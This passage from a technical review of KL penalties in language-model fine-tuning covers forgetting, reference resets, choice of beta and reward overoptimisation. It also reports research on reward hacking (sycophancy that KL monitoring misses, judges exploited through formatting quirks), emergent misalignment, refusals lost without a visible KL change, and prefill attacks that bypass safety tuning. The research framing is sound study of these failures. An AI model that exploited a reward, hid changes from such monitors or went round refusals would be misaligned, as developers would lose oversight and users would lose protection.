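A KL threshold can also reject a good policy. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, changed the reward model so that training would need no KL penalty. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model $\hat r$ and adjusts it to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\hat r] + \gamma\,L(\hat r),$$

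where the first average is over responses that best-of-n selects using $\hat r$ itself, $L$ is the error in predicting the labellers' choices, and $\gamma$ is a weight. The reward model learns to give lower scores to the responses that optimisation would pick, unless the comparisons support those high scores. If a response got a high score only because the comparisons said little about it, its score falls.

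On the Reddit summarisation task, best-of-n with the adjusted reward model beat the human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with the ordinary one. A policy then trained with PPO and no KL penalty moved far from the distribution of the training summaries, yet generally performed as well as or better than policies trained with DPO and χPO. A developer who had set a distance threshold using the ordinary reward model could have discarded this policy. The result fits Gao and colleagues' finding that quality peaks at a larger distance when the reward model is better.

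### Using drift to choose between rewards

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that tracking the KL distance of outputs is not enough to detect reward hacking during training. It argues that KL distance treats all deviations alike, so a policy can, for example, adopt a sycophantic tone with little increase in KL. The survey also says that severe overoptimisation routinely occurs under strict KL limits. This claim is stronger than the main measured curves support, since Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their runs, and Rafailov and colleagues saw early peaks mostly with small betas. As an alternative, the survey describes the Cluster Separation Index, which is used to look for extreme outliers in a model's internal representations.

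Drift has proved useful for the narrower purpose of deciding which of several rewards to trust. In work on combining rewards, Li and colleagues briefly trained a separate policy on each reward and chose the reward that moved its policy least. They reasoned that an exploitable reward may push the policy a long way towards a shortcut. In every setting they tested, with Qwen and Llama models on mathematics and programming, this procedure picked the correctness reward over rewards for qualities such as brevity or speed.

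Training then gave credit for the other reward only when an answer was also correct. Qwen3-4B, trained this way with a reward for brevity, solved 58% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22% when training added the two rewards together. Its answers were 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone.

This procedure compares distances under similar conditions and needs no fixed threshold, which avoids many of the problems above, but it could still choose badly. A reward that the model almost never earns would cause little drift because training would have little to reinforce. The choice can also depend on the unit, since the brevity policy was further from the reference per token but could be closer over whole responses. In the robot experiment, where the algorithm controlled the size of each update, choosing the reward with the least drift from the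 earlier-tuned starting point would have selected Robometer, the one that increased wrong-object failures.

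## Does KL distance predict forgetting and behaviour on other tasks?

A policy can do well on the task it was tuned for and still lose other abilities or stop refusing dangerous requests. The third sense of "in distribution" concerns these changes, which reward on the tuning task does not measure. Within a single tuning task, KL distance distinguishes training methods that cause a lot of forgetting from those that cause little. It works poorly as a fixed threshold across tasks, and it can fail to detect a complete loss of refusals.

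### Why the tuning prompts may reveal nothing

KL distance is averaged only over the tuning prompts. If those are mathematics problems, two policies that answer them identically have the same distance, even if one can no longer translate. The distance might still predict forgetting in practice, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt and a change on one task can spread to others.

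A developer could measure the change on older tasks directly, but a general-purpose model has too many to test. A measurement that needed only the new task would therefore be useful.

### The evidence that forgetting follows KL

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, to find a measurement that predicts forgetting. They tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and tuned OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can. The reinforcement-learning runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the supervised runs learned from correct answers written by stronger models.

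To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between accuracy on the new task and forgetting. Under reinforcement learning, scores on the unrelated tasks barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning also raised accuracy but caused substantial forgetting, most sharply in mathematics. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off on chemistry.

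Finding out what predicts forgetting takes many more runs, so the researchers used a smaller experiment. They trained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at clothing. The digit task was to tell even from odd, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Reinforcement learning rewarded every correct label equally, while supervised runs used arbitrarily chosen correct labels, such as 0 for all even digits and 1 for all odd ones. Counting checkpoints, each method produced about 500 models.

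The researchers then fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting against each of several measures of change. They measured the distances between output distributions on digit images only. In the table, R² is the share of variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
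| Weights, scaled by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Output probabilities, Euclidean distance | 0.56 |
| Internal activations, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Internal activations, sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

Supervised and reinforcement-learning runs fell on the same curve when forgetting was plotted against forward KL. Shenfeld and colleagues say that no other measure approached the predictive power of forward KL, but reverse KL, which developers usually monitor, came very close in this setting.

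They also rejected the idea that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes only a few weights. They traced that pattern to a low-precision number format that rounds small updates away. Models trained in a more precise format performed identically, even though the changes were no longer limited to a few weights.

For the language models, a quadratic in forward KL had an R² of 0.71. The researchers attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They compared forward KL with other predictors only on the small network, so their comparison does not establish that it is also the best predictor for language models.

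Distance and forgetting could correlate simply because supervised runs happen to move further and forget more. The researchers therefore changed the distance directly. For each digit image, they considered the label probabilities that would always give a correct answer, found the set closest to the pretrained network's, and trained on labels drawn from it. This supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, supervised training on the outputs of a policy tuned by reinforcement learning matched that policy's trade-off. Both results suggest that what the model learns to output matters more than which algorithm is used to train it.

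### Why reinforcement learning moves less

The digit task illustrates the proposed explanation. Suppose that, for an even digit, the pretrained network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 18% and each odd label 2%. A policy that drops the odd labels and keeps the even ones equally likely is always right, at a KL distance of $\log(1/0.9)$, or 0.11 nats. A policy that always answers 0 is also always right, but its distance is $\log(1/0.18)$, or 1.71 nats. Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and makes the correct ones more likely, which leads towards the nearer policy. Supervised training moves the network towards the distribution of its training labels, however far away that is.

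Shenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that, with rewards of 0 and 1, reinforcement learning converges to whichever always-correct policy has the smallest KL distance from the starting policy. The proof assumes conditions that neural networks do not generally meet, and it concerns reverse KL, although forward KL was the better predictor of forgetting. The theorem explains why these policies stay close to the starting policy, but the researchers say they have no mechanism to explain why staying close preserves old abilities.

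An experiment on the chemistry task compared four training methods to test the role of sampling. Two were on-policy, meaning they trained on responses sampled from the current policy, and two used responses from other sources. Only one method in each pair also learned from incorrect answers. At the same accuracy, the two on-policy methods forgot less and moved less from the reference policy, whether or not they used incorrect answers.

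### A second study and a weaker correlation

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also attribute reduced forgetting to on-policy data. They tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured the average loss of accuracy on the other tasks, including two safety tests. Training Llama 3.1 8B on a larger model's Countdown answers raised its accuracy on the puzzle by 25.5 points but lowered its average accuracy on the other tasks by 36.4 points. Training it with GRPO raised its Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points, with no average loss on the other tasks.

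They normally ran GRPO with a KL penalty at a beta of 0.05, so they repeated the runs with beta at zero. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar in every case except the Llama models tuned on instruction following. The penalty therefore does not explain most of the protection against forgetting. But the runs lasted only two epochs, and a penalty might matter more in a longer run.

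Chen and colleagues also measured forward KL from the initial policy, using 100 evaluation examples. In the table, "own answers" means supervised training on the initial model's correct responses, and "other model" means supervised training on a larger model's responses. Losses are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a gain.

| Tuning task | Training | Llama 1B loss | Llama 1B forward KL | Qwen 1.5B loss | Qwen 1.5B forward KL |
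|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Own answers | 6.9 | 52.4 | 3.0 | 25.0 |
| Instructions | Other model | 26.2 | 61.1 | 6.2 | 47.8 |
| Instructions | GRPO | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Knowledge | Own answers | 34.6 | 39.3 | 14.0 | 3.0 |
| Knowledge | Other model | 28.9 | 48.4 | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| Knowledge | GRPO | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Countdown | Own answers | 25.3 | 796.7 | 19.5 | 896.1 |
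| Countdown | Other model | 24.2 | 1,254.7 | 29.5 | 846.6 |
| Countdown | GRPO | −0.6 | 70.6 | 0.9 | 34.9 |

Over all 18 runs, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting is 0.52, which Chen and colleagues call moderate. When calculated separately for each tuning task from the same figures, the correlation is 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for each of the other two. Much of the weakness in the overall correlation comes from pooling tasks whose KL values differ enormously. No single KL threshold could predict forgetting across these runs, because Llama lost nothing at a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown, while Qwen lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0 after training on its own answers to knowledge questions.

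The high correlations within tasks mostly reflect the gap between GRPO and supervised training. Between the two kinds of supervised training, the run with the larger KL forgot more in only two of six comparisons. That is a small sample, but it gives little reason to choose between supervised runs by their KL.

### Do the two explanations agree?

Both papers find little forgetting without a KL penalty and attribute this to on-policy data. They disagree about whether on-policy data limits forgetting by keeping the KL distance small.

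Chen and colleagues instead model the policy as having one peak of probability for old knowledge and another for the new task. Supervised training minimises forward KL and reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL, both measured against the target policy that training aims for rather than the reference policy. Lambert describes the difference in terms of sampling, with supervised training drawing samples from the target and reinforcement learning drawing them from the policy being trained. In a simulation with normal distributions, supervised training stretched the new peak and took probability from the old one, losing 12% of the overlap with old knowledge. Reinforcement learning shifted the new peak and left the old one largely unchanged.

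This result depends on the policy already having a separate peak to move. With a single peak, reinforcement learning lost 70% of the overlap and supervised training lost 64%. Reinforcement learning also began to forget in the two-peak simulation when the researchers placed the new target further away. In their account, too, distance therefore contributes to forgetting, though it is not the only cause.

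Training on the model's own correct answers moved it further than *RL's Razor* would suggest. Keeping only the correct responses from the initial policy gives the distribution that Shenfeld and colleagues prove is closest to that policy among those that are always correct. Learning that distribution should keep the model nearby, yet these runs had 7 to 26 times the forward KL of GRPO. A likely reason is that each prompt had at most five sampled answers, so the model learned those answers instead of the distribution they came from. When Chen and colleagues sampled new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch, supervised training reached similar accuracy with mild forgetting or none, which suggests that fresh samples were needed to limit forgetting.

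### A KL penalty against broad misalignment

Training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can also cause emergent misalignment, in which the model begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents this. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, with the original model as the reference.

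This was supervised training, so the penalty compared the two models on the recorded answers instead of on the policy's own samples. In principle, such a penalty could be the same for a model that gives bad advice only about medicine and one that gives bad advice about everything, because both may behave identically on the medical training data.

The researchers nevertheless found a large effect. A language-model judge marked answers as misaligned if they were harmful but coherent. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions and to held-out questions from the tuning domain. Each figure comes from a single run.

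| Tuning data | General, no penalty | General, beta = 0.1 | Same domain, no penalty | Same domain, beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Law | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the broad misalignment in all four cases, and incoherent answers became much rarer. A 32-billion-parameter model gave similar results. But the penalty also removed between 31% and 62% of the narrow behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback, because they want a defence that stops harmful behaviour from spreading without blocking the narrow behaviour.

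Weaker KL penalties sometimes reduced broad misalignment while preserving more of the narrow behaviour. With beta at 0.03, a model tuned on insecure code kept nearly all of its narrow behaviour (50.2%), while broad misalignment fell to 0.5%. At the same beta, broad misalignment remained at 18.4% after tuning on legal data. Raising beta to 0.3 nearly eliminated broad misalignment in every domain, but it also removed most of the narrow behaviour.

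The penalty's effect on harmless tasks depended on how much the task required the model to change. The researchers created an algebra task in which arithmetic symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary training reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols. With beta at 0.1, accuracy stayed between 0% and 1%, although the model did well when the symbols kept their usual meanings. On questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, the penalised run scored 44.6% and the unpenalised run 41.6%. A penalty can therefore block learning that conflicts with the model's existing behaviour without blocking all new knowledge.

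They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a KL penalty and to 87.7% with beta at 0.1. With beta at 1.0, training lowered accuracy to 61.3%.

The protection may end once the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that misalignment spreads again after minimal further training without the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues also tested mixing in general-purpose training examples, equal to 5% of the tuning data. They chose examples to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than misaligned models did, and excluded refusals. This cut broad misalignment by 94% on average, kept the narrow behaviour and did not hinder the altered algebra task. However, between 11% and 15% of answers were incoherent, more than with the KL penalty. Unlike the penalty, this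 method trained the model directly on prompts outside the tuning domain.

### Safety changes in the first few tokens

Refusals are another problem for KL distance because they depend on a small part of the response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which studied Llama 2 and Gemma, found that safety tuning mostly changes the first few tokens. Once a response begins with an apology, the rest of the refusal usually follows, and an untuned model would continue it in much the same way.

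A short calculation shows how easily an average can hide such a change. Suppose the reference refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and a tuned policy only 1% of the time, and the choice is made at the first token. If the models agree on everything after that token, the KL distance on this prompt is

$$0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.01} + 0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 4.5 \text{ nats}.$$

Averaged over a 300-token response, this total of 4.5 nats is 0.015 nats per token. If harmful requests make up 1% of the monitored prompts, the total adds only 0.045 nats to the average KL distance per response. A run with a target of 6 nats could lose nearly all its refusals without a visible change in the measured KL. If the tuning data contain no harmful requests, the measured KL does not include the loss.

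The 2024 paper proposes a fine-tuning loss that restrains changes more strongly at early token positions, to make safety training harder to undo. An attacker can still bypass the opening with a prefill attack, which involves writing the first words of a compliant answer and letting the model continue. Resistance to this attack depends on how the model continues from those words.

KL distance gives little weight to resistance to prefill attacks. If a policy begins a harmful answer only 1% of the time, what it does next has a weight of 1% in the average. Suppose two policies begin harmful answers at this rate, but one continues as the reference does and the other breaks off and refuses, which adds 10 nats. Their KL distances differ by only 0.1 nats, although the second policy is far safer under a prefill attack.

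Measuring on recorded unsafe responses avoids this weighting. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used 200 such responses to measure how strongly training suppressed the unsafe tokens at each position. Across three models, average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a version that trains in stages. The staged version also resisted prefill attacks better. Standard DPO did have some effect beyond the opening, so its effect is concentrated in the early tokens but not limited to them.

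A model's activations may also contain safety information that does not show in its next words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful responses. Activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text much more clearly than activations at the generated words did, and the separation improved further into the response. KL distance compares only output probabilities, so it does not measure whether tuning has preserved this signal.

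## How do developers choose beta, change it during training, or move the reference?

OpenAI's researchers chose beta for InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models tuned to follow instructions, by training policies with several values and asking people to rate the answers (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Ratings were poor at 0 and at 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. The final models used 0.02, so a KL distance of 50 nats subtracted one point from a policy's reward. With beta at 2, the same distance would have subtracted 100 points.

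The best value of beta applied to one reward model and one run length. A standard run lasted 256,000 episodes in batches of 512, or 500 updates. The researchers plotted ratings against beta rather than KL distance, so we can't tell whether the penalty did anything that stopping earlier would not have done.

Raising beta did not preserve abilities the model had before tuning. On SQuAD, a reading test, the largest model scored 69.8 before tuning when given a few examples, 65.9 after supervised training and 52.0 after PPO. Ouyang and colleagues tried to repair such losses in a 1.3-billion-parameter model by raising beta, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. Even at a beta of 2.0, 100 times the usual value, the losses remained, and the reward fell sharply. Mixing PPO updates with ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's pretraining data worked much better, and brought the largest model's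 score back to 69.9. This is probably because the KL penalty is measured only on the tuning prompts, while the pretraining data cover a far wider range of text.

The number of steps still mattered with both safeguards in place. When the researchers doubled the length of the run, scores on SQuAD and a second reading test started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

### Why a published value does not transfer

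Beta sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of KL distance, so its value depends on the scale of the reward. The table shows how much the settings differ between experiments.

| Experiment | Reward | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Reward model | 0.02 |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B, fixed reference | Reward model | 0.03 to 0.08 tried |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B, reference replaced every 200 updates | Reward model | 0.2 to 0.4 tried |
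| School mathematics, Qwen 2.5 | Checks worth up to 5 points | 0.05 |
| Database queries, Gemma 4 | Checks worth up to 3.8 points | 0.005, then 0.001, then 0 |

Ackermann and colleagues ran the summary and mathematics experiments, and *ReToolSQL* reports the database experiment. A beta of 0.05 with a 5-point reward has the same optimum as a beta of 0.01 with that reward rescaled to 1 point.

GRPO complicates this conversion because it usually divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation, $s$, so multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing. When the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, it isn't divided by $s$, so a nominal beta of $\beta$ acts like a beta of $\beta s$ on the original reward. For a pass-or-fail reward and a large group, $s$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. The effective beta is therefore half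 the nominal one on a prompt the model solves half the time, and about a tenth of it on a prompt it solves 1% of the time.

If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the reward term vanishes and only the KL penalty acts on that prompt. *ReToolSQL* avoids this by discarding such groups. Ackermann and colleagues use a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the scale of their rewards matters. "GRPO with beta at 0.05" may therefore restrain the policy quite differently in two papers.

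Response length also affects the choice of beta. With a reward between 0 and 1, the bound given earlier limits the optimal policy's KL distance to $1/\beta$. At a beta of 0.02, the limit is 50 nats, which is 1 nat per token for a 50-token summary but 0.01 per token for a 5,000-token solution. Lowering beta to 0.001 raises the limit for the long solution to 0.2 nats per token. Long responses probably explain some of the very small beta values that developers use for reasoning models.

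The effect of a given beta can also depend on the software. If a program subtracts the average KL per token from the reward instead of the total KL, a beta of 0.02 on 500-token responses acts like a beta of 0.00004 on the total. DPO's beta works differently because it sets the size of a gap between two recorded responses.

### How much does the exact value matter?

The choice may matter little when a run keeps getting new labels. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds. In each round the policy wrote pairs of responses, a preference model labelled them, and a DPO-type loss updated the policy. Their method, DEPO, also adds a bonus for responses unlike those already compared. The bonus moves the policy towards text that the labels don't yet cover, which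 is reasonable because the next round will supply labels there.

The table gives results at three values of beta. The scores on GSM8K and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, are from the third round. The win rates compare the policy with the starting model.

| Beta | MMLU | GSM8K | Win rate after round 1 | Win rate after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63.06% | 77.28% | 80.5% | 92.3% |
| 0.03 | 63.23% | 78.39% | 80.2% | 92.8% |
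| 0.01 | 63.09% | 77.80% | 78.9% | 92.1% |

The middle beta had the best final results, but it never led by more than 1.1 points, and the paper's main results have margins of about 0.4 points on these measures. Two more rounds of training added 12 to 13 points to the win rate at every beta. The win rate comes from the same preference model that labelled the training pairs, so it is a proxy and could overstate the gain.

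Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of the exploration bonus along with beta to keep the product of the two constant, so their sweep doesn't isolate the effect of beta. It still suggests that a developer with a limited budget should try a few widely spaced values of beta rather than many close ones.

### Weaker penalties under verifiable rewards

GRPO originally included a KL penalty, but many developers have since weakened or removed it for tasks with verifiable rewards. These tasks have no learned reward model to overoptimise. In the experiments described earlier, Chen and colleagues used a beta of 0.05, and Tang and Munos used 0.001. Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty to let the policy move further from the base model, while Kimi K2's developers kept it for stability.

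In the GSM8K experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, a penalty of 0.05 lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about 8 points. They took that value from their experiments with reward models and did not tune it for mathematics. The result shows that 0.05 was too large for that model and task. It doesn't settle whether to drop the penalty, because a much smaller one might have done no harm.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *AGPO* that a minimal KL penalty kept training stable, but removing it sometimes gave better results. Their algorithm depends less on the penalty because it learns mainly by making wrong answers less likely. AGPO gives each wrong answer a fixed negative signal in addition to the usual comparison with its group. The reward produces no update when every answer in a group is correct. If every answer is wrong, AGPO still lowers the probability of all of them, whereas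 standard GRPO learns nothing.

The purpose is to preserve the base model's variety of correct solutions. Xu and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.1% | 96.7% |
| GRPO | 76.2% | 94.7% |
| AGPO | 77.2% | 96.6% |

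GRPO made the model right more often on the first try, but left it unable to solve some problems that the base model could solve in 256 tries. AGPO avoided nearly all of that loss. If training could remove wrong answers and keep the correct ones in their original proportions, it would reach the always-correct policy closest to the base model in KL distance. An algorithm can therefore limit unnecessary change without an explicit penalty.

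Accuracy can also decline during training with a verifiable reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH without a penalty and grouped the test problems by how often the base model solved similar ones. On the hardest group, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% by step 250, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. On the easiest group, it rose from 83.0% to 87.0% and then to 87.9% at the same steps. Averaging over all problems would partly hide the decline on the hardest ones.

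The case for a penalty is stronger when a language model judges the answers. The penalty prevented the collapse described earlier in the larger GSM8K model. It helped the 0.5-billion-parameter model much less, raising accuracy from 20.7% to 24.2%, so a penalty may prevent the worst exploitation of a judge and still leave a poor policy.

### Lowering beta during training

*ReToolSQL* uses a compromise, with a small penalty at the start that falls to zero after 80 steps. The aim is to preserve entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are. The KL distance contains entropy directly:

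$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big],$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy's responses. Lowering the KL distance therefore means keeping entropy high, writing text that the reference finds likely, or both.

The smaller Gemma 4 model started with an entropy of 0.40, which fell to 0.10 without a penalty and to 0.20 with the schedule. The schedule also raised final accuracy by 2.1 points when the model gave its single most likely answer and by 2.0 points when it took a vote among 16 answers.

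Lowering beta during training makes sense for GRPO, which learns only from differences between sampled answers. Varied answers early on help the policy find more correct solutions, and a penalty late in the run would hold it back after it had found them. However, the paper compares the schedule only with training without a penalty. A constant beta of 0.001 might have done as well, so the comparison supports using a small early penalty more than it supports lowering it later. A 31-billion-parameter model began with an entropy of only 0.17, which leaves less variety for a penalty to preserve.

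### Moving the reference

A developer can also keep beta fixed and replace the reference with the current policy, which is called a reference reset. The penalty drops to zero at the reset, then grows again as the policy moves away from the new reference. Earlier work on reasoning models introduced resets to stop a growing KL term from overwhelming the reward, and reset the reference whenever the reward stopped rising. Ackermann and colleagues reset it every 200 updates, which let training continue for a while after the reward had levelled off.

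In theory, resets achieve nothing that a smaller beta could not. Let $\pi_0$ be the original reference and $\pi_k$ the policy after $k$ phases. If each phase reaches its optimum, then

$$\pi_k \propto \pi_{k-1}\,e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\,e^{k r/\beta},$$

which is also the optimum for a single run with a beta of $\beta/k$. The objectives match as well. Substituting the formula for $\pi_{k-1}$ into the penalty gives

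$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{k-1}) = k\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \frac{\beta}{k}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\right) + \text{constant}.$$

In phase $k$, resetting the reference should have the same effect as keeping the original reference and dividing beta by $k$, except for the size of the updates.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. They compared a Pythia 1B run that used resets and a beta of 0.3 with one that used a fixed reference and a beta of 0.06. By step 1,200, when the two optima should roughly match, the proxy rewards were similar, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Resets also beat every fixed beta when the researchers plotted gold reward against distance from the original model. Dividing beta by the phase number worked better than any fixed value but worse than resets.

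The table gives each method's win rate against the dataset's own summaries, as judged by the gold model. "DPO with resets" is trust-region DPO, which applies the same idea to DPO.

| Model | Before preference tuning | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
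| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Since the algebra predicts no difference, the advantage must come from how real training departs from it. Each phase ends short of its optimum and leaves the policy with changes that the formula doesn't include. After a reset, the penalty preserves those changes, whereas a penalty measured from the original model works against them. Ackermann and colleagues similarly argue that resets keep the policy near a region where the reward model proved accurate in the previous phase, which a shrinking beta does not ensure.

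More updates between resets raised the gold reward reached at a given KL distance, which is evidence against treating steps and distance as interchangeable. The researchers settled on 200 updates between resets because larger values, such as 400, required too much compute.

The advantage did not hold for every model on AlpacaFarm, where all runs could stop early. Resets beat an ordinary KL penalty by 0.5 points for the smallest model but trailed it by 0.5 and 3.6 points for the other two. Resets seem most useful when a run is long enough for several complete phases, but these experiments don't establish that.

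### Distance from the original model

After a reset, the penalty no longer measures how far the policy has moved from the original model. A developer who watches only the penalty sees it rise, drop to zero and rise again, even though the policy may be moving steadily away from the original model.

Adding up the distances from each phase doesn't give the total distance from the original reference either. In the idealised model with normally distributed rewards, each phase moves the policy $D = \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats from its own reference, but after $k$ phases the policy is $k^2D$ nats from the original. Five phases of 4 nats each therefore total 100 nats, not 20. The square roots of the distances add up because each phase pushes in the same direction. If the phases pushed in different directions, the total could be smaller.

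The distance from the latest reference shows how strongly the current penalty restrains the policy. To compare a run with earlier curves of quality, developers need the distance from the original model, which requires keeping a copy of that model. If they also retrain the reward model on the policy's recent responses, the distance from the policy that wrote those responses becomes the better guide to where the reward model has data.

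### Resets in DPO

Gorbatovski and colleagues introduced trust-region DPO in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2025). Ackermann and colleagues say it was meant to prevent DPO from lowering the probability of both responses in a pair. In the table, resetting the reference model lowered DPO's win rate by up to 1.4 points for both Pythia models and raised it by up to 1.8 points for both Qwen models.

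Resetting the reference to the current policy returns the DPO log-ratio gap $h$ to zero for every pair, because $h$ compares the policy with the reference. Pairs that the policy already ranked correctly by a wide margin had almost stopped influencing training. After the reset they regain their initial weight, so DPO keeps training the policy on preferences it has already learned. With beta at 0.1, the target gap for a 90% preference is 22 nats, so four phases that each reach it leave a gap of 88 nats relative to the original model.

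IPO's fixed target does not cap the total gap either, because each phase adds another $1/(2\beta)$ to it. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets help DPO less than GRPO because DPO has no separate reward model with narrow errors that training could avoid.

### Penalising steep gradients

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the success of resets to the shape of the reward around the policy. Some errors in a reward model are narrow peaks, where a small change in the text produces a large change in score, as when a judge overrates a response because of an odd arrangement of brackets. If two similar responses deserve similar scores but receive very different ones, at least one score must be wrong. A policy on a broad plateau is less likely to depend on such errors.

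The size of the expected reward's gradient roughly indicates steepness. In the Pythia 1B run, the gradient jumped after each reset, while the reward was rising quickly, and shrank once the reward levelled off. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses, and the policy became less sensitive to small random changes in its weights. This correlation doesn't prove that smaller gradients caused the better accuracy.

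The researchers then penalised the gradient directly, in place of the KL distance:

$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\big\|^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights, $J$ for its average proxy reward and $\gamma$ for the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect, the program computes the gradient twice, the second time after slightly shifting the weights along the first gradient. The difference shows how quickly the gradient is changing. In one set of mathematics runs, this raised the time for each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small cost when generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

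| Task | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm win rate | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm win rate | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm win rate | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, program checks answers | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, program checks answers | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
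| GSM8K, language model judges answers | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, language model judges answers | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The gradient penalty did best in every row. These figures compare final policies, not policies at equal KL distance, so the gain could come from moving further, moving in a better direction, or both. The AlpacaFarm comparison is fairer than the mathematics one, which used an untuned KL penalty and a higher learning rate for the gradient penalty. When the researchers repeated the whole 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with new starting policies and reward models, the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty all three times, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Resets did best with the most accurate reward model.

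In another run, a strong gradient penalty made the reward model's error lower on the tuned policy's responses than on the starting policy's. This doesn't fit the usual argument for a KL penalty, which assumes that a reward model gets worse as the policy moves away from its starting point. Part of the improvement could be because the tuned policy's responses differed more clearly in quality, which would make them easier to compare.

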